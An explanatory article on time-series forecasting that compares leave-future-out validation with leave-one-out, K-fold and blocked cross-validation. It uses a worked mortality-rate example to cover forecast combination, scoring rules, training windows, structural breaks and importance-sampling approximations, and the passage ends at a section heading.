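# Leave-future-out validation, model weights and training windows in time-series forecasting

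## Forecasting one series with several models

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as a country's monthly unemployment rate or a shop's daily sales. Time-series forecasting uses the values observed so far to predict later ones. Statisticians have built many models for this, and two models that describe the past about equally well can give very different forecasts. A forecaster can pick one model or combine several.

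Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, trace the idea of combining forecasts back at least to the English statistician Francis Galton, who in 1906 found that the average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was remarkably close to its real weight. The modern literature grew out of a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger. Wang and colleagues argue against simply choosing the best model, because the data are noisy and both the right form of the model and its parameter estimates are uncertain. Bosch, Shchur and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting*, add that in large benchmarks no model beat all the others on every dataset. But learning the weights for a combination uses up some of the data, and a single series may not have much to spare.

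### Forty death rates and two simple models

Suppose a pension fund wants to forecast the annual death rate of 65-year-old men in some country for 2019 to 2028, using the forty annual rates from 1979 to 2018. *Bayesian model averaging for mortality forecasting using leave-future-out validation* (Barigou, Goffard and colleagues, 2021) uses five established mortality models and data from the same forty years for men aged 50 to 90 in France, the UK, the USA and Japan. Two much simpler models and invented round figures are enough to show the arithmetic.

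Suppose the rate was 12.9 deaths per 1,000 in 1979 and 11.0 in 1998. The no-change model, which forecasters also call the naïve forecast, predicts that every later year will equal the last observed one, so from 1998 it forecasts 11.0 for good. The second model is a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + c + \varepsilon_t$$

In the drift model, each year's rate $y_t$ is the previous year's rate plus a constant yearly change $c$ (the drift) and random noise $\varepsilon_t$. Fitting a model means estimating its unknown constants from data. The estimate of $c$ is the average yearly change, $(11.0 - 12.9)/19 = -0.1$, so the forecast for 2008, ten years ahead, is $11.0 - 10 \times 0.1 = 10.0$.

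### Training, validation and test years

How closely a model fits its training data is a poor guide to how well it will predict. The textbook chapter *Evaluating forecast accuracy* gives this as the reason for holding some data back, typically about 20% of the sample, depending on the length of the series and how far ahead the forecast must reach. Barigou and colleagues fitted their models to a training window of 1979–1998, scored them on a validation period of 1999–2008 to set the models' weights, and used a test period of 2009–2018 only to judge the finished forecast.

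The forecaster holds back two periods, one for tuning the weights and one for testing them. Weights tuned on 1999–2008 will look good on those years, partly because they fit that decade's random variation, so only years that played no part in the tuning give a fair test. The test period here is a quarter of the series, slightly more than the textbook's usual share, because checking a ten-year forecast requires ten years of outcomes.

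The forecast origin is the last date whose data a forecast may use, and the horizon is the number of steps from the origin to the date being forecast. With 1998 as the origin, the forecast for 1999 has a horizon of one year and the forecast for 2008 has a horizon of ten years. Leakage occurs when information from after the origin reaches the model, and it can make the model's score misleadingly good.

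A single origin is a thin basis for judging anything. Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, warns that an outlier or a shift in level can let a poor model beat a better one on a single split purely by accident. The usual remedy is to move the origin forward a year at a time, forecasting afresh from each one. The forecaster then has to decide what happens to the training window as the origin moves. An expanding window keeps all the past data and grows by a year at each step, whereas a rolling window keeps a fixed length and drops its oldest year whenever it takes in a new one. With a rolling window of twenty years, three successive origins look like this:

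| Forecast origin | Expanding window | Rolling window | Target at horizon 1 | Target at horizon 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 1979–1998 (20 years) | 1979–1998 (20 years) | 1999 | 2008 |
| 1999 | 1979–1999 (21 years) | 1980–1999 (20 years) | 2000 | 2009 |
| 2000 | 1979–2000 (22 years) | 1981–2000 (20 years) | 2001 | 2010 |

The last column shows that the validation period can score a ten-year forecast only from the first origin, because 2009 and 2010 belong to the test period. *Forecasting age distribution of deaths across countries* (2025) shows the same effect on a larger scale. It holds out the last 20 years, which gives 20 forecasts at a horizon of one year, 19 at two years, and so on down to one at twenty. Here, ten validation years give ten one-year forecasts but only one ten-year forecast, and the pension fund cares about the ten-year forecast.

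The first origin can't be too early either, because a model fitted to very few observations can't forecast sensibly. Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, therefore set a minimum number of observations, $L$, that a model must have before its first forecast counts. $L$ was 25 out of 200 in their simulations and is 20 out of 40 in the death-rate example. For short series, Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, mention the compromise of starting with an expanding window and switching to a rolling one later.

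### Scoring one forecast

Suppose the rate in 2008 was 10.6. The drift model's forecast of 10.0 missed by 0.6, so its squared error is $0.6^2 = 0.36$. The no-change forecast of 11.0 missed by 0.4, for a squared error of 0.16. A lower squared error is better, and squaring means that one large miss adds more to the total than several small misses that sum to the same size.

Squared error scores a single number, called a point forecast. A pension fund also needs to know how far wrong that number could be, which is why many models give a probability distribution. If the yearly noise in the drift model has a standard deviation of 0.16, the total noise over ten years has a standard deviation of $0.16 \times \sqrt{10} \approx 0.5$. Ignoring any error in the estimate of the drift, the forecast for 2008 is then a bell curve centred on 10.0 with that standard deviation.

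The log score is the natural logarithm of that curve's height, the probability density, at the value that actually occurred. At 10.6 the density is 0.388 and the log score is −0.95. A narrower forecast, also centred on 10.0 but with a standard deviation of 0.2, has a density of 0.0222 at 10.6 and scores −3.81. A wider one with a standard deviation of 1.0 scores −1.10. All three have the same squared error, but their log scores differ because the log score penalizes overconfidence much more heavily than vagueness.

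Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define the log score with a minus sign in front, so lower is better. They note that the literature contains versions with and without the minus sign. The figures above omit it, so higher is better. Under either convention the score is strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the distribution they believe in.

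The log score on a single outcome is weak evidence about a model, so forecasters add up log scores over many outcomes. The expected log predictive density (ELPD) is the expected value of this sum on new data. Computing it exactly would require knowing the process that generates the data, so forecasters estimate it from the model's log scores on observations left out of the fitting.

### Combining forecasts

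A combined point forecast is a weighted average. If model $k$ forecasts $\hat y_k$ and has weight $w_k$, the combination is

$$\tilde y = \sum_k w_k\, \hat y_k$$

where the weights are usually zero or more and sum to one. With a weight of 0.6 on the drift model and 0.4 on the no-change model, the forecast for 2008 is $0.6 \times 10.0 + 0.4 \times 11.0 = 10.4$. Its squared error is 0.04, smaller than either model's own. That happened because the two models missed on opposite sides of 10.6 and their errors partly cancelled. Had the rate come out at 9.8, below both forecasts, the combination's squared error would have been 0.36, against 0.04 for the drift model alone and 1.44 for no change.

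For whole distributions the forecaster averages the densities instead, an operation that Wang and colleagues call linear pooling:

$$\tilde p(y) = \sum_k w_k\, p_k(y)$$

If the no-change forecast also has a standard deviation of 0.5, its density at 10.6 is 0.579. The pooled density there is then $0.6 \times 0.388 + 0.4 \times 0.579 = 0.465$, and the pool's log score is −0.77, which is between the drift model's −0.95 and the no-change model's −0.55. The forecaster averages the densities before taking the logarithm, and this order affects the score.

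The pool's mean is 10.4, the same as the combined point forecast. Its variance has two parts,

$$\tilde\sigma^2 = \sum_k w_k \sigma_k^2 + \sum_k w_k (\mu_k - \tilde\mu)^2$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of model $k$, and $\tilde\mu$ is the mean of the pool. The first part is the average of the models' own variances, 0.25. The second comes from their disagreement, and here it is 0.24. The pooled standard deviation is therefore 0.7, wider than either model's 0.5. Wang and colleagues note that this can help when the individual models are overconfident. When each model already states its uncertainty correctly, the same widening can leave the pool underconfident.

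### Breaks and shocks

So far the example has assumed that the death rate follows one process for forty years. It may not. A structural break is a lasting change in the process that generates the data. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, write this down as a regression in which $m$ break dates cut the series into $m+1$ stretches, or regimes, each with its own coefficients. In the drift model a break could be a change in $c$:

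$$y_t = y_{t-1} + c_j + \varepsilon_t \quad \text{for } T_{j-1} < t \le T_j$$

where $T_1, \ldots, T_m$ are the break dates and $c_j$ is the drift in regime $j$. The forecaster doesn't know the dates and has to estimate them along with everything else. Belgian mortality gives a real case. Barigou and colleagues fitted a model to the years from 1959 on and found that its time trend was roughly flat between 1960 and 1970 and then fell steadily as people began to live longer.

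A one-off shock also shifts the data, but the old process resumes afterwards. To imitate a pandemic, Barigou and colleagues raised deaths in the French data by 5% in 2016 and 2017, then lowered them by 2% in 2018. The 2018 drop reflects the argument that some people who die in a pandemic are frail and would have died soon anyway.

After a break, the earlier years describe a process that no longer operates, whereas after a shock they are still a good guide and the unusual years mislead. Near the end of the series, where the difference matters to a forecaster, the two can look identical. Some cases also fall in between. Liu and Zhou (2026), in *The Long Shadow of Pandemic*, show that US life expectancy at age 35 fell by roughly 2 to 2.5 years during the worst of Covid-19. It recovered mildly in 2022 and 2023 but stayed well below its earlier level, and Liu and Zhou model the effect as fading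 over several years, at a different speed for each cause of death. Someone forecasting from the end of 2020 had a single unusual data point and could not have known whether it reflected a break, a shock or something in between.

### Three decisions about the same forty years

A forecaster with several models has to decide how to test them, how to weight them and how much history to fit them on.

A forecaster can test models with leave-future-out validation, which scores a model only on data later than everything used to fit it. Another method is leave-one-out cross-validation, which removes each year in turn, fits the model to all the others, including later ones, and scores it on the missing year. The forecaster can give every model the same weight or learn the weights from validation scores, for instance by stacking, which looks for the weights that give the combined forecast the best score.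 Bayesian model averaging (BMA) weights each model by its posterior probability, which is its probability given the data used to fit it. The training window can start at the first observation or later.

These decisions would be separate if data were unlimited. With the test period set aside, the example has thirty years left, 1979 to 2008, and every choice draws on them:

| Plan | Years for fitting | Years for validation |
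|---|---|---|
| All history, no validation period | 1979–2008 (30) | none |
| All history, short validation period | 1979–2003 (25) | 2004–2008 (5) |
| All history, long validation period | 1979–1998 (20) | 1999–2008 (10) |
| Drop the first ten years, long validation period | 1989–1998 (10) | 1999–2008 (10) |

Each year used for validation is unavailable for training. Equal weights and BMA need no separate validation period, so both can use the first row. Barigou and colleagues gave BMA all thirty years, while the methods that learn from validation scores had twenty. Leave-one-out cross-validation also avoids this trade-off, since it uses every year for both fitting and scoring, but it lets later years inform the forecasts of earlier ones.

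The last row shows the trade-off in the third decision. Ten years might be enough to fit the drift model, which has only a constant and a noise level to estimate, but the mortality models that actuaries use have many more parameters. Barigou and colleagues tried histories of different lengths in their simulations. With the shortest history and a ten-year validation period, they had only the eleven years 1989–1999 for fitting. Starting earlier gives more training data, with the risk that the extra years come from a different regime.

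A long training window can include data from before a structural change. In an example from *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026), the mean of a 500-observation series changes after the 250th observation. A window of the latest 250 observations contains only the new regime. A window of all 500 has twice the data, but its average is about halfway between the old and new means. Van Berkum, Antonio and Vellekoop (2016) observe in *The impact of multiple structural changes on mortality predictions* that most mortality models also produce projections that are highly sensitive to the choice of training years, because they project forward with a random walk with drift or something close to it.

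Validation has another drawback that the table doesn't show. The scores for 1999–2008 belong to models fitted on data up to 1998, but the pension fund's forecast starts from 2018, so the weights reflect the performance of models fitted two decades earlier. When Barigou and colleagues made forecasts for 2019–2028, they moved the validation period forward to 2009–2018. That brings the weights up to date but leaves no years for an independent test until new data arrive. If a break occurred during the validation years, the forecaster would have fitted the models on one regime and chosen the weights partly on another.

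Forty annual values is a short series for these methods. Bosch and colleagues took their validation windows from the end of the training data, each as long as the forecast horizon. To have enough data, they kept only series at least eight horizons long. A ten-year horizon would therefore require eighty years of death rates, twice what the pension fund has.

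## Testing models only on data later than their training data

Leave-future-out validation uses up years of data, which is a problem when the series is short. The argument for using it anyway is that leave-one-out cross-validation is easier than forecasting, because the model can use the years on both sides of the hidden one. A pension fund forecasting from 2018 has only earlier data. Information about the hidden year can leak into a leave-one-out score directly, from the neighboring years, or indirectly, through constants that the forecaster estimates from later data.

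### How later years leak into the score

Take the drift model again, with a drift of −0.1 a year and yearly noise of 0.16. Suppose the death rate was 11.0 in 1998, 10.7 in 1999 and 10.6 in 2000. From 1998, the forecast for 1999 is a bell curve centred on 10.9 with a standard deviation of 0.16. Leave-one-out supplies the 2000 rate as well. Working back from 2000, the model puts the 1999 rate at 10.6 + 0.1 = 10.7. The forward and backward estimates are equally reliable, so the best prediction is their average:

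$$\hat y_{1999} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(y_{1998} + c) + (y_{2000} - c)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}(11.0 + 10.6) = 10.8$$

The standard deviation falls to $0.16/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.11$, and the log score at the true value of 10.7 rises from 0.13 to 0.87. (Log scores can be positive, because a curve this narrow rises above 1.)

The drift $c$ has cancelled out, so the no-change model with the same noise level would make the same prediction for 1999, and for every other year with a neighbour on each side. Yet the two models' forecasts from 1998 for 2008 differ by 1.0 death per 1,000, which is the difference the fund cares about. The interpolated prediction also has a standard deviation of 0.11 for every such year, compared with 0.5 for a real ten-year forecast.

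The problem also arises in astronomy. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Radial Velocity Analysis Using Leave-one-out Cross-validation* (2026) analyses measurements of how fast stars move towards or away from the Earth, which astronomers use to find planets. When the noise in nearby measurements is correlated, interpolating between neighbouring measurements partly predicts a withheld one, so leave-one-out becomes less sensitive to slower changes. The paper describes leave-future-out or withholding whole blocks of data as better suited to judging the slowly varying parts of a model.

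Later data can also leak, less obviously, through the estimated constants. From 1979 to 1998 the rate fell by 0.1 a year, but over the next ten years it fell only from 11.0 to 10.6. The average yearly change over 1979–2008 is $(10.6 - 12.9)/29 \approx -0.08$. Leaving out the 1999 rate does not change this average, which depends only on the first and last years. A leave-one-out prediction of the 1999 rate from the 1998 rate would therefore use a drift that reflects the slowdown after 1998, which nobody could have measured in 1998.

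The amount of leakage depends on how the software defines leaving a point out. For autoregressive models, which predict each value from the last few, Bürkner and colleagues score each value by its density given the earlier values and the model's parameters. This prevents direct interpolation, but the parameters are still fitted to data that include later years. Their leave-one-out scores for these models therefore involve less leakage than the 1999 example.

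Leave-future-out validation splits the data by date, which removes both kinds of leakage. *Leave-Future-Out Beyond Time Series* (Naguib, 2026) extends the idea to survival models, which predict the time until an event, and also splits their data by date.

### The M-step-ahead score

Leave-future-out validation repeats the real forecasting task from every past date that allows it. Bürkner and colleagues write the score as

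$$\mathrm{ELPD}_{\mathrm{LFO}} = \sum_{i=L}^{N-M} \log p(y_{i+1:M} \mid y_{1:i})$$

Here $N$ is the number of observations, $i$ is the forecast origin and $M$ is the number of later values each forecast covers. The data up to the origin are $y_{1:i}$, and $y_{i+1:M}$ is shorthand for the next $M$ values, $y_{i+1}$ to $y_{i+M}$. At each origin, the forecaster fits the model to the first $i$ values and takes the log of the density the model gives to the next $M$. The sum starts at $L$, the minimum number of observations before the first forecast, and stops at $N-M$ because later origins have fewer than $M$ values after them.

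For the pension fund's data up to 2008, $N = 30$ and $L = 20$, so the sum has ten terms when $M = 1$ but only one when $M = 10$.

The formula uses the joint density of the whole path of $M$ values. For the drift model with known constants, the joint density of a ten-year path is the product of ten one-year densities, each conditional on the year before, so a ten-step score mostly measures how well the model describes yearly steps. A fund that cares only about the rate in 2008 should instead score the density of that one year. Bürkner and colleagues therefore treat leave-future-out as a family of schemes that is not tied to one prediction task. *A Bayesian Ensemble Projection of Climate Change and Technological Impacts* (2025) uses the one-step version to compare models of crop yields.

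For the drift model the whole calculation takes a moment, because fitting means computing one average and one standard deviation. Bayesian models are slower. Fitting one produces a posterior distribution, which states how plausible each set of parameter values $\theta$ is, given the data and the modeller's prior assumptions. To get the forecast density, the forecaster takes the density that each set of parameter values gives to the next $M$ values, weights it by how plausible the posterior makes that set, and integrates over all possible sets.

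There is usually no formula for the integral, so the forecaster draws a few thousand values of $\theta$ from the posterior with a simulation method called Markov chain Monte Carlo and averages the forecast density over the draws. The posterior $p(\theta \mid y_{1:i})$ is different at every origin, and using one fitted to later data would reintroduce leakage. Exact leave-future-out validation therefore needs a new fit at each origin, or $N - M - L + 1$ fits. For a series of 200 values with $L = 25$ and $M = 1$, that is 175 fits per model.

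### Reweighting the draws instead of refitting

Bürkner and colleagues avoid most of these fits with importance sampling, which uses draws from one distribution to stand in for draws from another by giving them unequal weights. They fit the model to the first $L$ observations and score the first forecast exactly. When the origin moves forward, they keep the old draws and weight each one by the density it gave to the observations that have arrived since the last fit. If the last fit used observations up to $i^\star$, the raw weight of draw $s$ at origin $i$ is

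$$r_i^{(s)} \propto \prod_{j=i^\star+1}^{i} p(y_j \mid y_{1:(j-1)}, \theta^{(s)})$$

This follows from Bayes' rule. The posterior at origin $i$ is the prior times the densities of all observations up to $i$. The posterior at $i^\star$ has the same factors up to $i^\star$, so those cancel in the ratio and only the densities of the new observations remain.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the fit to 1979–1998 produced only three draws of the drift: −0.2, −0.1 and 0.0. In 1999 the rate falls by 0.3, from 11.0 to 10.7. With yearly noise of 0.16, the density of that change is highest under the draw of −0.2, and the weights, scaled to sum to one, are 0.566, 0.315 and 0.119. Reweighting moves the average drift from −0.1 to about −0.14 without refitting the model, and the centre of the forecast for 2000 is 10.56. When the 2000 rate arrives, each weight is multiplied by the density of the newest change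 under its draw.

The weights become less even as observations accumulate. Eventually a handful of draws can have almost all the weight, so an average over thousands of draws depends on only a few. To stabilize the average, Bürkner and colleagues use Pareto smoothed importance sampling, which Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024) describe in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*. The method takes the largest weights, which with 4,000 draws means the top 189, and fits them with a generalized Pareto distribution, a family of curves that describes the upper tail of many distributions. It then replaces the 189 weights with 189 evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted curve, none of them above the largest raw weight, so that a single extreme draw can no longer dominate the result. The older remedy was to cap every weight at a fixed limit, but Vehtari and colleagues found that this could be too severe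 and bias the estimate.

The fitted curve's shape parameter, $k$, shows when reweighting has stopped working. A larger $k$ means the weights have a heavier tail. Below 0.5 the weights have a finite variance, and quadrupling the number of draws halves the error. Between 0.5 and 1 the error of unsmoothed importance sampling shrinks in proportion to $S^{k-1}$, where $S$ is the number of draws. Halving the error takes about ten times as many draws at $k = 0.7$ and about a thousand times as many at 0.9. In the experiments of Vehtari and colleagues, the smoothed estimate was reliable up to about 0.7.

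Bürkner and colleagues refit the model when $k$ exceeds 0.7. They fit it to all the data up to that origin, score that forecast exactly, and restart the reweighting from the new draws.

The method can also move backward through the series, by fitting the model once to all the data and then removing observations from the end. According to a reply in *Leave-future-out cross-validation for time-series models*, a discussion on the forum for the statistical language Stan, the developers first did this and switched to moving forward after an anonymous hint. A posterior based on fewer data is usually wider, so when moving forward its draws cover the narrower posterior that comes next, whereas draws from a narrow posterior may miss parts of a wider one. The backward version needed a stricter limit of 0.6 to be accurate. With that limit, in simulations of their most complex process, Bürkner and colleagues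 had to refit the model at 12% of observations, compared with 2% when moving forward.

### Simulations and two real series

Bürkner and colleagues tested the approximation on simulated series from six processes, which had a constant mean, a linear trend or a quadratic trend, with or without autoregressive noise in which each error depended on the previous two. Every series had 200 values, and forecasting began after 25. They forecast one and four steps ahead with limits on $k$ of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and ran 100 trials per condition.

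The approximate scores were centred on the exact ones, with little scatter, in all conditions. The method had to refit at no more than 3% of observations, and a limit of 0.7 was as accurate as 0.5. Results for squared error were similar. Leave-one-out scores were too high for every process except the constant one, and the bias was worst for series with a trend. This fits the account of leakage above. Leave-one-out can interpolate a trend from data on both sides of a point, while a forecaster has to extend it beyond the data, where the effect of a small error in the slope grows.

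They then applied the method to two real series. One is the water level of Lake Huron in each of the 98 years from 1875 to 1972, which they modelled with an autoregression on the previous four years, starting after 20 years. The other is the date on which the cherry trees blossomed in Kyoto, in records that reach back to the ninth century. For the blossom dates they fitted a flexible smooth curve and started after 100 observations. The one-step scores were:

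| Series | Forecasts scored | Exact leave-future-out | Approximate leave-future-out | Leave-one-out | Refits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Huron water level | 78 | −93.48 | −93.62 | −88.9 | 3 |
| Kyoto cherry blossom | 727 | −2345.7 | −2344.9 | −2340.3 | 6 |

On Lake Huron the approximation is off by 0.14 in total and leave-one-out by about 4.6. Over 78 forecasts, 4.6 is 0.06 each, so leave-one-out overestimated the density of a typical observation by about 6%. Leakage inflates the cherry blossom total by a similar amount, 5.4, but over 727 forecasts this comes to less than 1% each. The blossom dates vary a lot from year to year around a slowly moving average, so knowing the later years probably doesn't help much in predicting any single one.

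Part of the gap also comes from the amount of training data. At the first Lake Huron origin, the leave-future-out fit has 20 years of data and the leave-one-out fit has 97. More data give more precise parameter estimates, whether they come from before or after the predicted point. The early leave-future-out scores may therefore be too pessimistic about a final model fitted to all 98 years. The paper doesn't compare the two methods on the same number of training years, so the effect of training size can't be separated from the effect of time order.

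The approximation is somewhat less accurate four steps ahead. For Lake Huron, the exact score was −411.41 and the approximate score was −412.78. For the cherry blossom data, they were −9348.3 and −9345.5. These totals are about four times the one-step totals because each year is included in up to four forecasts. For Lake Huron, the approximation was considerably off on a few forecasts that were hard for the model. Leave-one-out has no comparable figure because it predicts one value at a time.

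### Scoring one model and ranking several

Each of these numbers describes a single model. In the simulations, Bürkner and colleagues always fitted the model that had generated the data, so they did not test whether either method would favor a wrong model. *Cross-validation FAQ* (Vehtari, 2020) lists assessing one model and comparing several as separate uses of cross-validation. If leave-one-out overrates two models by the same 4.6, the difference between their scores is still correct, and so is their ranking.

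In the Stan forum discussion *Leave-future-out cross-validation for time-series models*, someone who knows the methods well guesses that leave-one-out and leave-future-out would usually rank models in the same order. They expect leave-one-out to show smaller differences between models that describe change over time differently. They also split a model into two parts, which in a mortality model would describe how the underlying death rate moves from year to year and how recorded deaths scatter around that rate. They think leave-one-out is probably enough to judge the scatter, but leave-future-out is better for judging the movement. The thread offers no experiment to support these guesses.

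In the drift example, the shrinkage can go as far as a tie between the drift and no-change models on every interior year. This happens when leave-one-out hides a value completely and the noise level is the same, so only the years at the ends can separate the models. If the score instead uses each year's density given the year before, as Bürkner and colleagues do, the drift stays in the prediction and the models can still be told apart. Forecasters who use leave-one-out to choose between trends should check which of these scores their software computes.

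Leave-future-out scores are noisy, so they can also lead to choosing the wrong model. In *Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors*, Cooper, Simpson and colleagues (2023) simulated a choice between two regression models 500 times, using cross-validation that split the data into ten parts. As the dependence between successive values grew, adding up separate log scores for each value picked the worse model increasingly often. When they instead scored each held-out part with one joint density, the rate of wrong choices barely changed as dependence rose.

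Separate scores ignore how errors are correlated. Suppose a model implies a correlation of 0.9 between two successive errors, each with a standard deviation of one. The joint log density is about 9.5 lower for errors of 1 and −1 than for errors of 1 and 1, yet the separate scores of the two pairs are identical. Cooper and colleagues therefore treat both leave-one-out and leave-future-out as a first pass when dependence is not very strong. Otherwise they recommend leaving out several observations and scoring them jointly, even when the task is to predict one step ahead. A leave-future-out score with $M$ above one does this, so $M$ need not match the forecaster's horizon. However, their experiments concerned the regression part of the model, and the pension fund's problem is mainly about the trend.

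Researchers disagree about when leave-one-out is invalid for a time series. Aki Vehtari, who helped develop approximate leave-future-out, argues in *When LOO and other cross-validation approaches are valid* (2018) that its validity depends on the prediction task, while defenders of ordinary cross-validation go further.

### Limits and software

Bürkner and colleagues stress that the uncertainty of a leave-future-out score is hard to quantify. The main problem is the finite number of observations, since the error from reweighting is small as long as $k$ stays below 0.7 and a few thousand draws make the simulation error negligible. For one-step forecasts, they suggest a standard error computed from the spread of the individual log scores. For $M$-step forecasts, which overlap, they suggest using only every $M$th one. With ten validation years and a ten-year horizon, that leaves the pension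 fund with a single score and no standard error.

They also warn that it may be unwise to score autoregressive models on forecasts too far ahead, at least with the approximation. In their experiments the method was roughly 25 to 100 times faster than exact validation, but its computing time still grows in proportion to the length of the series. For a forty-year series and a model that fits in seconds, exact refitting is simpler and avoids having to check whether the approximation is accurate.

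The published method also assumes an expanding window. With a rolling window, the forecaster would also have to remove old observations by dividing each draw's weight by the density of each removed observation under that draw. The same division made the backward version less stable, so a rolling window would probably require more frequent refitting.

Several R packages support leave-future-out validation. Version 2.10.1 of *loo*, by Vehtari, Gabry and colleagues, has no ready-made function for it but includes a worked example with code to adapt. In mvgam, a package for time-series models with smooth curves, the function `lfo_cv` does the whole calculation on an expanding window. By default it starts after 30 time points, or earlier if that would leave fewer than ten forecasts to score, but the documentation calls this value essentially arbitrary and advises users to change it. The package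 dynamite also reports a standard error, though its rOpenSci documentation warns that this ignores any correlation between successive scores. The walker function described in *Leave-Future-Out Cross-Validation* offers both the exact and the approximate calculation.

The defaults are worth checking. All the approximate functions just named refit when $k$ exceeds 0.7, but Vehtari and colleagues now recommend a lower limit, $1 - 1/\log_{10} S$, when the number of draws $S$ is below about 2,200. The *loo* help page *Diagnostics for Pareto smoothed importance sampling (PSIS)* gives the same rule. The example in mvgam's documentation uses 600 draws, for which the limit would be 0.64. The bmgarch function *Leave-Future-Out Cross Validation (LFO-CV)*, for models of changing volatility, defaults to the backward version, which needed more refits and a stricter limit in the simulations.

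## Using ordinary cross-validation on time series

Leave-future-out validation avoids leakage, but on the death-rate data up to 2008 it gives only ten one-year scores, while leave-one-out on the yearly changes gives twenty-nine. If the score differences between two models are roughly independent from year to year, the standard error of their average is about 1.7 times as large over ten years as over twenty-nine. Leave-future-out also uses shorter training windows, which can make a model that needs a lot of data look worse than it will be in use. A slightly biased comparison with little noise may pick the better model more often than an unbiased, noisy one.

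K-fold cross-validation, the usual alternative, divides the observations at random into K parts, often ten, and scores each part with a model fitted to the others. Leave-one-out is the extreme case, with one observation per part. Bergmeir and Benítez, in *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation*, object that the common practice of holding back only the end of a series doesn't make full use of the data. Cooper and colleagues think the best design is unlikely to exclude every later observation.

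### The series as a table of rows

To fit an autoregression, a forecaster can rewrite the series as a table with one row per prediction. With one lag, and invented figures for the yearly change in the death rate, three of the rows are:

| Year | Predictor: change in the previous year | Target: change in this year |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| 2000 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| 2001 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

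Suppose K-fold hides the 2000 row. The hidden target, −0.1, is still in the training data as the predictor in the 2001 row. This doesn't leak the answer if the errors are unrelated, because the 2001 row is used to estimate how one year's change depends on the change before it, and the error in 2001 contains no information about the error in 2000. Each row already includes the past values that matter for its target, so shuffling the rows loses no information.

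*A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* (Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo, 2018) shows formally that K-fold cross-validation is valid for purely autoregressive models whose errors are uncorrelated. The result covers many machine-learning methods, because these often use only lagged values as inputs. For the K-fold functions in the R package forecast, R-bloggers' *cross validation for time series* (2016) gives the rule that the method suits any model whose predictors are lagged values of the series itself.

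The algebra is short for a model with one coefficient, $y_t = \phi y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$. Let $\hat\phi_{-t}$ be the estimate of $\phi$ from every row except row $t$. The expected squared error on the hidden row is

$$E\big[(y_t - \hat\phi_{-t}\,y_{t-1})^2\big] = \sigma^2 + E\big[(\phi - \hat\phi_{-t})^2\, y_{t-1}^2\big] - 2E\big[\hat\phi_{-t}\,y_{t-1}\,\varepsilon_t\big]$$

The first term is noise that no model can remove. The second comes from misestimating the coefficient and is the one that should decide between models. The third is the leakage, which is zero under leave-future-out because the estimate uses only earlier data and nothing in the past predicts $\varepsilon_t$. Bergmeir and colleagues in effect treat it as negligible for K-fold too. In their simulations on stationary series of 200 values, K-fold gave more accurate error estimates than holding out the end of the series.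 (A stationary series has a constant mean, variance and correlation between neighbouring values.) The holdout used only a single split, though, which is the weakest way to respect time order.

The newest challenge, Lusompa's (2025) *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, shows that uncorrelated errors don't force the third term to zero. The error in 2000 is part of the change in 2000, which is the predictor in the 2001 row, so it affects the estimated coefficient. The resulting bias can differ between candidate models and could therefore change their ranking, but it disappears as the series grows. Lusompa gives no figure for its size, so his argument removes the guarantee for short series without showing that K-fold does badly on them. He suggests that forecasters who are worried about the bias use schemes that hide blocks of data.

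### Where the result stops applying

Leaving out a lag that matters breaks the main assumption, that the model's errors are uncorrelated. If a change depends on the previous two years and the model uses only one, the effect of the missing year ends up in the errors and makes them correlated across neighbouring rows. Extra lags don't cause this problem, and Bergmeir and colleagues give a model with more lags than it needs as a typical case where K-fold works, with cross-validation revealing any overfitting. A forecaster can check the assumption by testing the fitted model's errors for correlation over time.

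Trends are a second problem. K-fold lets a smooth curve over calendar years interpolate, even though the curve uses no lagged values. Modeling yearly changes instead removes a steady trend and reduces the drift model to a constant with no predictors. K-fold is then valid as long as the drift stays the same. After a change such as the slowdown from 1998, the estimated drift again leaks information from later years into the predictions.

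The argument for shuffling also depends on the horizon, because it applies to one-step forecasts. The pension fund might build rows whose target is the change over ten years. The changes from 1989 to 1999 and from 1990 to 2000 share nine of their ten yearly shocks, so in the drift model their errors have a correlation of 0.9. Random K-fold can train on one of these rows and test on the other.

### Blocks and gaps

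Several schemes keep the later data but separate the hidden values from their neighbours. Blocked cross-validation hides a run of consecutive years instead of scattered ones. The h-block scheme hides one year and also drops $h$ years on each side of it. The hv-block scheme hides $2v+1$ consecutive years, drops $h$ on each side, and then moves the whole arrangement forward one year at a time. For the thirty years 1979–2008, a single fold of each could look like this:

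| Scheme | Years scored | Years dropped | Years left for fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random five-fold | six scattered years | none | 24 |
| Blocked five-fold | 1997–2002 | none | 24 |
| h-block, $h=3$ | 1999 | 1996–1998, 2000–2002 | 23 |
| hv-block, $h=3$, $v=2$ | 1997–2001 | 1994–1996, 2002–2004 | 19 |
| Leave-future-out from 1998 | 1999 | 2000–2008 | 20 |

On a series this short, the hv-block scheme leaves fewer years for fitting than leave-future-out does at its first origin, but it produces 26 folds, compared with ten origins for leave-future-out. A larger $h$ gives more protection against correlated neighbours but leaves less training data, and the forecaster usually doesn't know how far the dependence extends.

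Blocks and gaps prevent only one of the two kinds of leakage. They stop a model from interpolating between adjacent years, but it can still estimate the drift from later decades.

### Scoring hidden years together or one at a time

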